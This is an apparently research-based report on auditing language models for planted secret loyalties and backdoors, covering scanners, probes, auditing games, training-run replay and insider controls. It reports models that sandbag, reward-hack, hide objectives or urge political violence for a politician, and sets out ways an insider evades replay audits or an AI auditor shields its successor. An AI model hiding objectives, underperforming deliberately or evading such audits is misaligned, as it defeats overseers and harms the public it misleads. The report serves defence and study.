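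The scanner collects this leaked text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next word. If the backdoor always gives the same response, the trigger also makes the output much more predictable.

Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In some models, a single word or word fragment was enough. This could make triggers far easier to find. If the first four letters of the twelve-letter trigger described earlier were enough, a search would take less than half a second instead of about 3,000 years.

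Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, so it would be more likely to find a loyalty that produces a fixed slogan after a password than one that slants policy advice.

### Reading the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. TrojAI's evaluators built probes for 40 language models with known trojans. For each trojan, they collected activations from inputs that set it off and from inputs that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. If a new input's activations lie far along the resulting direction, the input has probably set off the trojan.

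Across the trojans, the best probe for each had a median score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In most cases the signal was clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But building these probes required the trigger, and an auditor who has the trigger has already found the backdoor. The probes would be more useful for monitoring a model in service after someone has discovered a trigger.

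The scores also depended on how closely the trojan tied its response to its trigger. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A broad loyalty would presumably be harder to detect this way, because the connection between situation and response would be even looser.

### Auditing games with human teams

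In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it. This tests the auditors as well as their detectors. Testing a detector on its own doesn't show how well an auditor chooses what to try or interprets the results.

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted, and they had trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams discovered it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger add that auditors with access to the model's internals could recover hidden objectives, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

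An auditor who is told to look for a flaw may report one even in a clean model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore included clean models as decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which Marks and colleagues had not done. Sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during an evaluation, is different from a loyalty but poses a similar problem for auditors, because the model behaves differently under conditions they don't know.

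The red team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, produced five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign. To mislead the auditors, the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models and could consult a weaker model that they knew was clean.

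The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. This helped them identify the sandbagger they had missed, but their final score was two out of five, which they could have achieved by accusing every model.

The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team struggled to tell which results to trust. A clean reference model didn't prevent these errors, presumably because two models can differ for many harmless reasons.

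The game had only one blue team, so we can't infer from it how often auditors in general would fail. In an easier practice game, where the red team did little to hide anything, black-box methods mostly worked, although the blue team still missed one sandbagger. How well an audit works evidently depends a great deal on how hard the attacker tried to defeat it.

### AuditBench and automated auditors

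Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor instead. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods, one stricter than the other, to train the models not to reveal it.

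The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor could hardly give a developer ten accusations without knowing which one was true.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
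| Raw text for the model to continue, in generated batches | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message, in generated batches | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the auditor supplies, in generated batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated scenario tester | 30.9% |
| Adjustments to the activations meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the auditing agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the audited model to continue raw text, it never did so.

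One result particularly relevant to loyalties involved models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent let the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. As with Microsoft's scanner, the clue came from part of the training data that the model had leaked.

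Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with the stricter concealment training. An attacker who had read the paper could choose the second combination. On models trained that way, nine of the twelve tools made the agent less successful, and the best raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

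White-box tools helped the agent a little on the easiest models and slightly hurt its performance on those with stricter concealment training. The agent often failed to use what the tools revealed. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can label, picked up features connected with the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty adjustments did more damage, because they led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these claims.

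A better investigator might use the same tools more effectively, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of prompts to matter less as agents improve. They also warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal workings.

The researchers also had to correct an accidental giveaway in their own models. An error in the data for the stricter concealment training had taught some models to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they checked, and almost all of those affected came from models with that training. They fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, later researchers might have built detectors that recognised the mistake instead of the hidden behaviour. Detectors trained on a public collection of hardware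 trojans carry a similar risk.

### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested auditors against a more carefully hidden loyalty. Their models encouraged a user to take extreme and harmful action, such as political violence, if the user had extreme views and the action would help a particular politician. Otherwise, they behaved as ordinary assistants. The models had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

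In 200 new conversations that met the conditions, models of all three sizes showed the loyalty at about the same rate (70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%). It appeared in no more than 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme, and in no more than 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew that these could include secret loyalties. Level 3 added the activation condition but not the principal, and level 4 added the principal but not the condition. At level 5, the auditor knew both.

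The auditors tried five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. Each technique had ten prompts, and the auditors ran each prompt three times. At levels 1 to 3, all five techniques failed on every model. The table shows how often they detected the loyalty at level 4.

| Technique | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
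| Supplying the start of the model's private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Having the model write both sides of the conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The best result, 17%, was five successes in 30 attempts. With samples this small, the differences between techniques and model sizes may be noise. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is more informative. Auditors who knew what activated the loyalty but not whom it served found nothing, while those who knew the principal sometimes succeeded. A list of likely principals may therefore help an auditor more than a theory about the trigger.

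A model's apparent confession is weak evidence of a planted loyalty, because leading questions often cause models to describe secret objectives they don't have. An AI judge flagged 106 of the static audits' results as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that only 71 were genuine.

The researchers also ran Petri, which holds a whole conversation and adapts to the model's answers, 20 times per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, it couldn't reliably distinguish loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A small model may go along with extreme requests, so an auditor needs to know how often a clean model gives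 such answers.

The lower rates under Petri also suggest that the loyalty didn't carry over well to unfamiliar conversations. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker with better data could fix this. That would make the loyalty more useful to its principal, but an automated audit might also trigger it more easily.

All of these audits were black-box, so they don't show whether white-box methods would also have failed. Lamerton and Roger mention earlier research in which simple probes detected backdoored models, but it is still unclear whether probes would work on models trained to evade them.

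### Comparing how a model treats different principals

An auditor without a clean version of the model can compare how the model treats different possible principals. The auditor runs the same scenario several times, changing only the name of the person who would benefit, and checks whether the model favours one of them.

Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. When the auditor knew the activation condition, the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures. The static techniques gave a similar result, with a detection rate of 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. When the auditor didn't know the condition, Petri's measures showed no meaningful difference between the politicians.

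This method is therefore better for checking a specific suspicion than for finding a loyalty from scratch. Suppose an auditor has 50 possible principals and 100 possible activation conditions. Testing each combination 20 times would take 100,000 conversations, and a person or program would have to judge each one. The auditor could reduce the work by starting with the most likely principals.

The auditor should also compare people who are as similar as possible, since a model may treat two politicians differently because their public records differ. But a loyal model can also favour people who resemble its principal. The least selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled its principal. (The researchers think the true figure was closer to 13.) Using those politicians for comparison would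 have made the favouritism look smaller.

### Screening the training data

An auditor who can also see the training data has a much better chance of finding a planted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with different amounts of ordinary ones and trained a model on each mixture. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was, on a scale of 1 to 5.

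| Share of poisoned data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | How often the trained model showed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 55.5% |

At the highest share, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, so probably fewer than half of them received the top rating. A single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, so this isn't a serious problem. By contrast, the static techniques succeeded in at most one of 30 attempts on these three models, even when the auditor knew the principal.

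Diluting the poisoned data made it harder to find and did not clearly weaken the loyalty. But the loyalty needed far more poisoned examples than a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, and a screener might notice any of the extra ones.

These conversations were relatively easy to recognise because they openly encouraged extreme acts. Examples of slightly favourable policy advice would look much less alarming, and the Phantom Transfer experiment showed that harmful training data can look innocent. A buyer who receives only the finished weights can't screen the data. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably need data screening and white-box methods as well as black-box tests.

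### Undetectable backdoors and removal without detection

Better testing may never be enough to find some backdoors. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

A digital signature can hide a backdoor's trigger from black-box tests. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Suppose a model misbehaves only when part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. An auditor who could find a triggering input through black-box tests could also forge signatures, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the trigger is too. The xz backdoor used a private key for much the same purpose.

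An auditor who could read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights wouldn't help an auditor find a backdoor. Their proof doesn't show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a large language model.

It also applies better to backdoors triggered by a password than to broad loyalties. Someone has to send the signed input, which suits an attacker who wants to take control of a model at a chosen moment. A model that looks for chances to help its principal must respond to ordinary situations, which an auditor can also create. The auditor may not think of the right ones, but cryptography doesn't stop them from trying.

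A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. According to Reese and colleagues, work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that this could be practical. For example, suppose a model is meant to multiply numbers by 3, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 when the input is 7. To get the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 5, asks the model about 7 + 5 = 12 and about 5, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get 36 − 15 = 21. This gives the right answer without the defender asking about 7 directly or knowing that it is the trigger.

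The trick works because the rules of multiplication let the defender calculate one answer from others. No such rules exist for advising a minister on trade policy, so defenders of language models usually try to train the backdoor out instead.

The sandbagging game provides some support for this approach. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved the benign models too, which made it unreliable for detecting sandbagging but was harmless when the goal was repair. They recommend that developers use it routinely, without first trying to prove that a model is sandbagging. They caution that models that underperform only when no password is given may be easier to repair than models that sandbag for other reasons.

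Other attempts at removal have been less successful. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because the methods they tested can weaken a trojan but can't guarantee that nothing remains. These methods can also make a clean model slightly worse. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, researchers tried to remove a backdoor by training the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

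To remove sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues needed a correct answer to the kind of question the model was underperforming on. Training on other tasks didn't work. Someone trying to remove a loyalty would similarly need examples of impartial behaviour in the situations where the model favours its principal, so they would still have to guess what those situations are.

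## Controlling and reproducing a training run

If a developer cooperates, an auditor can check whether the released weights came from the training run the developer declared. This check doesn't require guessing a trigger or a principal. Any departure from the declared run is worth investigating, whatever its effect on the model, just as any difference between a chip and its layout is.

### The records an auditor needs

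The developer has to record everything that influenced the result, including the starting weights, the training data, the versions of the code and each grader, the random seeds that determine the order of the data, and configuration settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). The developer should also keep intermediate checkpoints and the name of whoever approved each change. Storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge, makes later changes detectable.

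*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a public manifest of this kind, containing a random seed and fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. Some files are easy to forget, such as the model's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* recommends protecting the constitution in the same way.

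*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must contain besides the weights if someone is to resume training from it: the training algorithm's two running averages for each weight, the position in the learning rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. A checkpoint that lacks any of these can look fine and still lead to different weights from those of the original run.

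The records should also show where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to save the web address and date of each collected text, the name of the model that generated each synthetic example, and a log of every filter applied. They suggest storage that allows data to be written once and never changed.

A developer can link log entries in a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) notes that an intact chain doesn't show that the program writing the log recorded events accurately. An insider who controls that program can put false entries in the chain from the start.

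### One undeclared batch

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 6,400 conversations in 200 steps of 32 conversations each, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. An engineer who wants the model to favour a particular supplier runs a private copy of the data-loading program, which replaces the declared conversations in steps 121 to 125 with undeclared ones. The model trains on 160 conversations that nobody else has seen, 2.5% of the total.

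| Record | Would it expose the undeclared conversations? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the dataset | No, because the declared file hasn't changed |
| Code version | Only if someone independently confirms which code ran |
| Configuration and random seed | No, because the engineer changed neither |
| Hash of the data used at each step | Yes, unless the engineer's program wrote the log |
| Approvals | No, because the engineer never asked for approval |
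| Hash of the final weights | No, because nobody knows what the honest hash would have been |
| Checkpoints at steps 120 and 140 | Yes, if someone replays the steps between them |

If an auditor starts from checkpoint 120 and trains on the declared data for 20 steps, the result won't match checkpoint 140. The engineer could save a false checkpoint 140, computed from the declared data. But the undeclared data has to change the weights at some point before release, so the mismatch would only move to a later part of the run.

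A better option for the engineer is to add the 160 conversations to the dataset before anyone hashes it. Every record will then be accurate, and a replay will match. Xia and colleagues say their system cannot detect harmful data that the trainer has declared. The approval record is useful here because it shows who added the conversations and who accepted them.

Replay therefore works like diverse double-compiling, which shows that reviewers are reading the right source code but not that the code is harmless. An insider who expects a replay has to put the poison in the declared data, where screening like that in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* might find it.

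Reinforcement learning needs more records, because the model writes answers during training and learns from their scores. The developer has to save those answers, their scores and the exact grader. If an insider corrupted the grader before the run, a replay would reproduce its corrupted scores, so an auditor has to test the grader separately.

### What a signature proves

A developer can digitally sign a model's weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a model-signing project whose software hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list. If someone later swaps a file on a download site, the signature check will fail.

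SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework that covers how developers build a product. At its lowest level, a developer supplies a statement describing the build process and its main inputs. Higher levels require a hosted build service to sign the statement and keep the signing key away from the people whose software it builds. For an AI model, such a statement could name the training code, the dataset and the starting weights.

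A signature shows who released the weights, but not that the weights are clean. Jia Tan, for example, signed the xz releases that contained the backdoor. A trustworthy statement from a build service of what the archive was built from would have made Tan's attack harder, because the archive contained a file that wasn't in the repository. But the statement would still have been accurate if Tan had put the whole attack in the repository. Likewise, an insider who poisons the declared data will get a properly signed model with a truthful account of its origin.

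Signatures and hashes are more useful after training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model served to customers has the same hash as the approved one, ideally using hardware that the operator can't alter. They add that an attacker could leave the weights unchanged and replace the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The system prompt needs a hash too, because a malicious one could contain the password for a backdoor.

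Correct weights and a correct prompt may not be enough to rule out a backdoor, because companies often compile a model to make it run efficiently on particular hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a compiler that adds a backdoor at this stage. The backdoor always worked when its trigger was present and had no effect on other inputs. The trigger for text was a pattern that doesn't occur in Wikipedia.

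Records of the data and training would not have revealed this backdoor, because it didn't exist until training was over. Clifford and colleagues conclude that provenance has to cover the whole process, including the compiler and the hardware specification. The auditor should therefore hash the compiled model as well, and have someone else compile it with separately obtained tools.

### Why a repeated run gives different weights

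An auditor who repeats a run with the same data, code and seed will usually get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

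Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split long sums across thousands of parallel units. Different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders, which can change the rounded result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons that results differ. When multiplying and adding, some hardware rounds once and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat certain tiny numbers as zero, but Nvidia's don't by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different hardware, and changing the number of machines can change which examples the model processes together.

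Machine-learning software often has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. An outside auditor with different equipment may still get different results. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), these differences can build up over a training run until the models behave differently, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

*SciCheck* (2026) points out that a training run may have no single correct result. Two honest runs with different random starting weights will end with different but equally valid weights. But if the auditor fixes the starting point and the data, a few steps of training are reproducible apart from small rounding differences. Most practical methods therefore check short stretches of a run.

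### Checking training without an exact match

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and others proposed in 2021, was an early method of this kind. The trainer saves intermediate states, and the verifier replays the stretches of training with the largest updates and accepts results close enough to the saved states. An attacker can try to keep malicious updates small so that the verifier doesn't replay them, or try to fabricate a history close enough to pass. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 security analysis of the method as a reason to be careful about what a replay proves. Donaghy and colleagues add that the method could miss a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

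Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a statistical test in 2023 that requires less compute. A model temporarily fits the examples it was just trained on unusually well, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the trainer claims to have just used. But the declared data can still show the effect if the trainer has also used undeclared data. Liu and Sharma (2026) tested the method in *Training Witnesses* and found that it couldn't reliably detect such additions. This gap is serious because planting a loyalty is likely to involve adding data.

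Megha Srivastava and others tried to remove the small differences between machines. Their 2024 method, as *Hawkeye* describes it, rounds intermediate results during training so that errors don't accumulate. If one machine computes 2.3001 and another 2.2999, both results become 2.3. The trainer and verifier must also agree on how to round values near a rounding boundary, or their machines may round in opposite directions.

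Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a developer show that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the data. Liu and Sharma consider most of these proofs too slow to be practical. They mention one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Exact replay at a price

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed all the differences for one language model. They wrote a library called RepOps that does every calculation in a fixed order and follows the same rounding rules on all supported hardware. They also fixed the order of the training data, so it doesn't depend on the number of machines. Anyone can download a checkpoint, replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit with the published record.

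The model, OPEN-1B, has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in about 30 days on 48 GPUs. At the main batch size of 4.7 million tokens, that is roughly 85,000 steps. One person could not replay them all on an ordinary computer, so the team hopes that many volunteers will each check some.

Training this way on the full cluster was about five times slower than with standard software, not counting the time spent hashing the model's state at every step. With hashing, the speeds in the paper imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times. The researchers think they can eliminate most of the hashing time. Partly because of the overhead, they trained their model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model from the Allen Institute for AI, and their model scores worse on benchmarks.

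Donaghy and colleagues say that checking every operation guarantees that the model "was trained exactly as declared". The guarantee depends on the replay software being clean. If RepOps contained a backdoor that altered training, every volunteer who used it would reproduce the same corrupted weights, as happens with a corrupted compiler. A second, independently written library would make such an attack much harder. *Hawkeye* could help, since it reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, according to Xia and colleagues.

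Exact replay is easier for fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so each checkpoint is much smaller.

### Replaying part of a run

Replaying a whole training run takes about as much computing time as the original run. If ordinary training takes one unit, training the way OPEN-1B was trained takes at least five, and a full replay at the same speed takes about five more. Replaying a random fifth of the run would add only about one.

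After the developer has sealed the records, the auditor must choose what to replay in a way the developer could not have predicted. Otherwise an insider could limit tampering to the parts that nobody will check. Xia and colleagues' design bases the choice on random numbers that a public source releases after the records are sealed.

If a run has N steps, an insider altered k of them and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is 1 − C(N−k, s)/C(N, s), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. In the invented run, five of the 200 steps were altered, so picking ten steps gives a 22.8% chance, and reaching 90% would take 74 steps.

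The auditor has to start each replay from a checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, checking step 130 means replaying all ten steps from 121 to 130, and ten such checks would replay about 105 steps on average, more than half the run. Checking any step from 121 to 140 would expose the engineer, because each of those replays passes through step 121. This raises the chance of detection to about 66%. If the engineer had instead altered steps 136 to 140, just before the next checkpoint, the chance would fall back to 22.8%. An auditor can avoid this weakness by replaying whole segments from one checkpoint to the next.

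OPEN-1B has a public checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides its training run into about 850 segments. The table gives approximate chances of detecting tampering in a run of that length.

| Share of segments replayed | One segment altered | Ten altered | Fifty altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

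Sampling works well against tampering spread over much of a run, but poorly against an insider who needs to tamper with only one segment. Even a 20% chance of detection might deter an employee who would face dismissal or prosecution, but a foreign intelligence service that could try again with someone else might accept those odds.

Auditors can try to improve their odds of picking an altered step by checking suspicious steps first. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of the weight updates. The top-ranked steps included 9 of the 15 in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped an update. With this ranking, an audit with a 90% chance of picking an altered step took 49% and 67% less time for two types of learning-rate change, but 38% more time for skipped updates. The trainer also supplies the figures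 used for the ranking, so a dishonest trainer could smooth them. A sensible auditor would still check a large random sample of steps.

Liu and Sharma's system checks individual updates during training. A program running beside the trainer fingerprints the weights at every update and recomputes a random 1% of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, these checks increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In their tests, the system almost always detected data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

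Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If an insider puts one poisoned document in each of 250 updates, checking 1% of the updates has a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned update. If the insider packs the same documents into ten updates, the chance falls to about 10%. Concentrating the documents might not plant the backdoor as well, but the insider could test that in private.

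The system also relies on a small signing program that runs on the trainer's own machines and is disguised to make it hard to analyse. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is one use they propose. The assumption is weaker when the suspect is a state or an engineer who administers those machines.

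### Approval rules that bind executives

Records and replays protect customers only if the company releases the model that the auditor checked. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three levels of protection. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt, audits the trained model, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B leaves out the data tracking. Under Plan C, the company only audits the model.

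An insider at a Plan C company can fine-tune a loyal model separately and put it in place of the audited one, without poisoning any data. Moving to Plan B therefore removes the easiest attack. Forethought regards Plan B as a temporary measure and Plan A as the goal, and suggests that companies may need to start building the tracking systems well before the risk becomes serious.

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that more than one person should have to authorise changes to datasets, data filters and released models. They also want someone independent to confirm that the released model matches an approved checkpoint, and a release log that states who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is meant to behave. They suggest planting known malicious examples in the data to check that the filters still catch them. Their proposals for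 the US government include voluntary technical standards and exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security.

These controls have to apply to senior people too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that executives are unusually well placed to plant a loyalty, partly because they are likely to remain in power. In a summary of their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Under zero trust, the system checks every request, and nobody gets access because of rank or past behaviour.

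A two-person rule does little if one person can fire the other. For the rule to bind a chief executive, at least one required approval should come from someone the executive doesn't control, such as an external auditor. The release system should also block any release without that approval, because an executive can pressure staff to ignore a written policy. Companies will need some way to override the block in an emergency, but each override could send a record directly to the outside approver.

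Removing an executive's direct access to training data and weights would cause little disruption, since few executives need to edit either. It is harder to prevent an executive from giving an apparently legitimate order to a team that does have access. Requiring a written reason for each change would at least let a later investigator compare that reason with what the team did.

### Costs and current practice

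Storage is one of the main difficulties. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep snapshots of every training step but expect this to create major bottlenecks. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the weights and the two running averages take up 1.2 terabytes if each number uses four bytes. Saving them at each of 85,000 steps would require about 100 petabytes, while saving every hundredth step would require about one. If replay is exact, the auditor can recompute the steps between snapshots.

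Controls also slow people down. A researcher who tries dozens of small changes a day can't wait for a second signature on each. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their proposals reduce productivity enough to prevent companies from adopting them. Separating the teams that build data filters makes it harder for one insider to learn how to evade all the filters, but it may produce worse filters and leave a few people with knowledge of the whole system.

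The objection is stronger for exploratory research than for the few runs that lead to a released model. A company could let researchers experiment freely, then rebuild the chosen model from approved code and data under full controls. Hashes, sealed logs and independent approval for those runs should cost little compared with training. A fivefold slowdown is much harder to justify for pretraining, but might be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run. Banerjee and Aarne also expect insiders to have a better chance of success during post-training, so post-training is a sensible place to begin.

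Developers of open models have publicly done the most to make training runs reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models whose developers released the data and training recipe along with the weights. Outsiders can study these models but can't reproduce them exactly. OPEN-1B's training run can be replayed exactly, but it is far smaller than those of the leading commercial models.

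Much less is known about the companies that build those models. Forethought's January 2026 note guessed that they were at Plan C. Five months later, Banerjee and Aarne judged that security for AI infrastructure and checks on training data were both still significantly underdeveloped. A company could have better controls than it has disclosed, but customers would need an independent auditor to confirm it.

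## When AI systems train or audit their successors

An approval rule protects a model only if the approver is independent of whoever made the change. At the leading AI companies, AI models now make many of the changes and help review them, so an auditor has to treat earlier models as possible insider threats. A model with a secret loyalty might pass it to its successor during training, or fail to report it when auditing that successor.

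### How much of the work AI systems do

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is based on lines of code, which Anthropic concedes measure quantity better than quality. The company also can't trace every line Claude wrote, so the true share may be higher. Pistillo and colleagues later put the share above 90%.

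Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written about 90% of its own code. Similarly, when a compiler compiles itself, each new version is compiled by an earlier one.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the share as 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

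These percentages depend on Claude's own judgment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude researched how people and AI systems had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each type of task was. The ratings may well be accurate, but they are weaker evidence than outside ratings would be, because a model from the same family produced them.

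In a newer study, METR, an outside nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with considerable uncertainty, and found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

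Anthropic could redact the study, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. More generally, information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

For an audit, which jobs the models did matters more than what percentage of the work they led. A model that led only 1% of the work could still have graded every answer in the final stage of training.

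### Four ways to shape a successor

A model can write the code that trains its successor. Reviewers can read that code, and an ordinary backdoor in it would look much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, but the volume of code makes review difficult. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

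A model can also generate training data. People can read the data but may not be able to tell what a model will learn from it, as the Phantom Transfer experiment showed.

When a model trains its successor by grading answers, it leaves auditors less text to inspect. If it compares a million pairs of answers and a bias toward one company determines 1% of its choices, the successor receives 10,000 corrupted signals. When the two answers in each of those pairs are about equally good, each choice will look like a matter of taste, and only a statistical test that groups the choices by company could expose the pattern.

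Finally, a model can audit its successor. The auditor can do harm without changing the new model, because an existing loyalty survives if the auditor doesn't report it. This can happen without deception, since an auditor that shares its successor's favouritism may rate the favoured answers as correct and find nothing to report.

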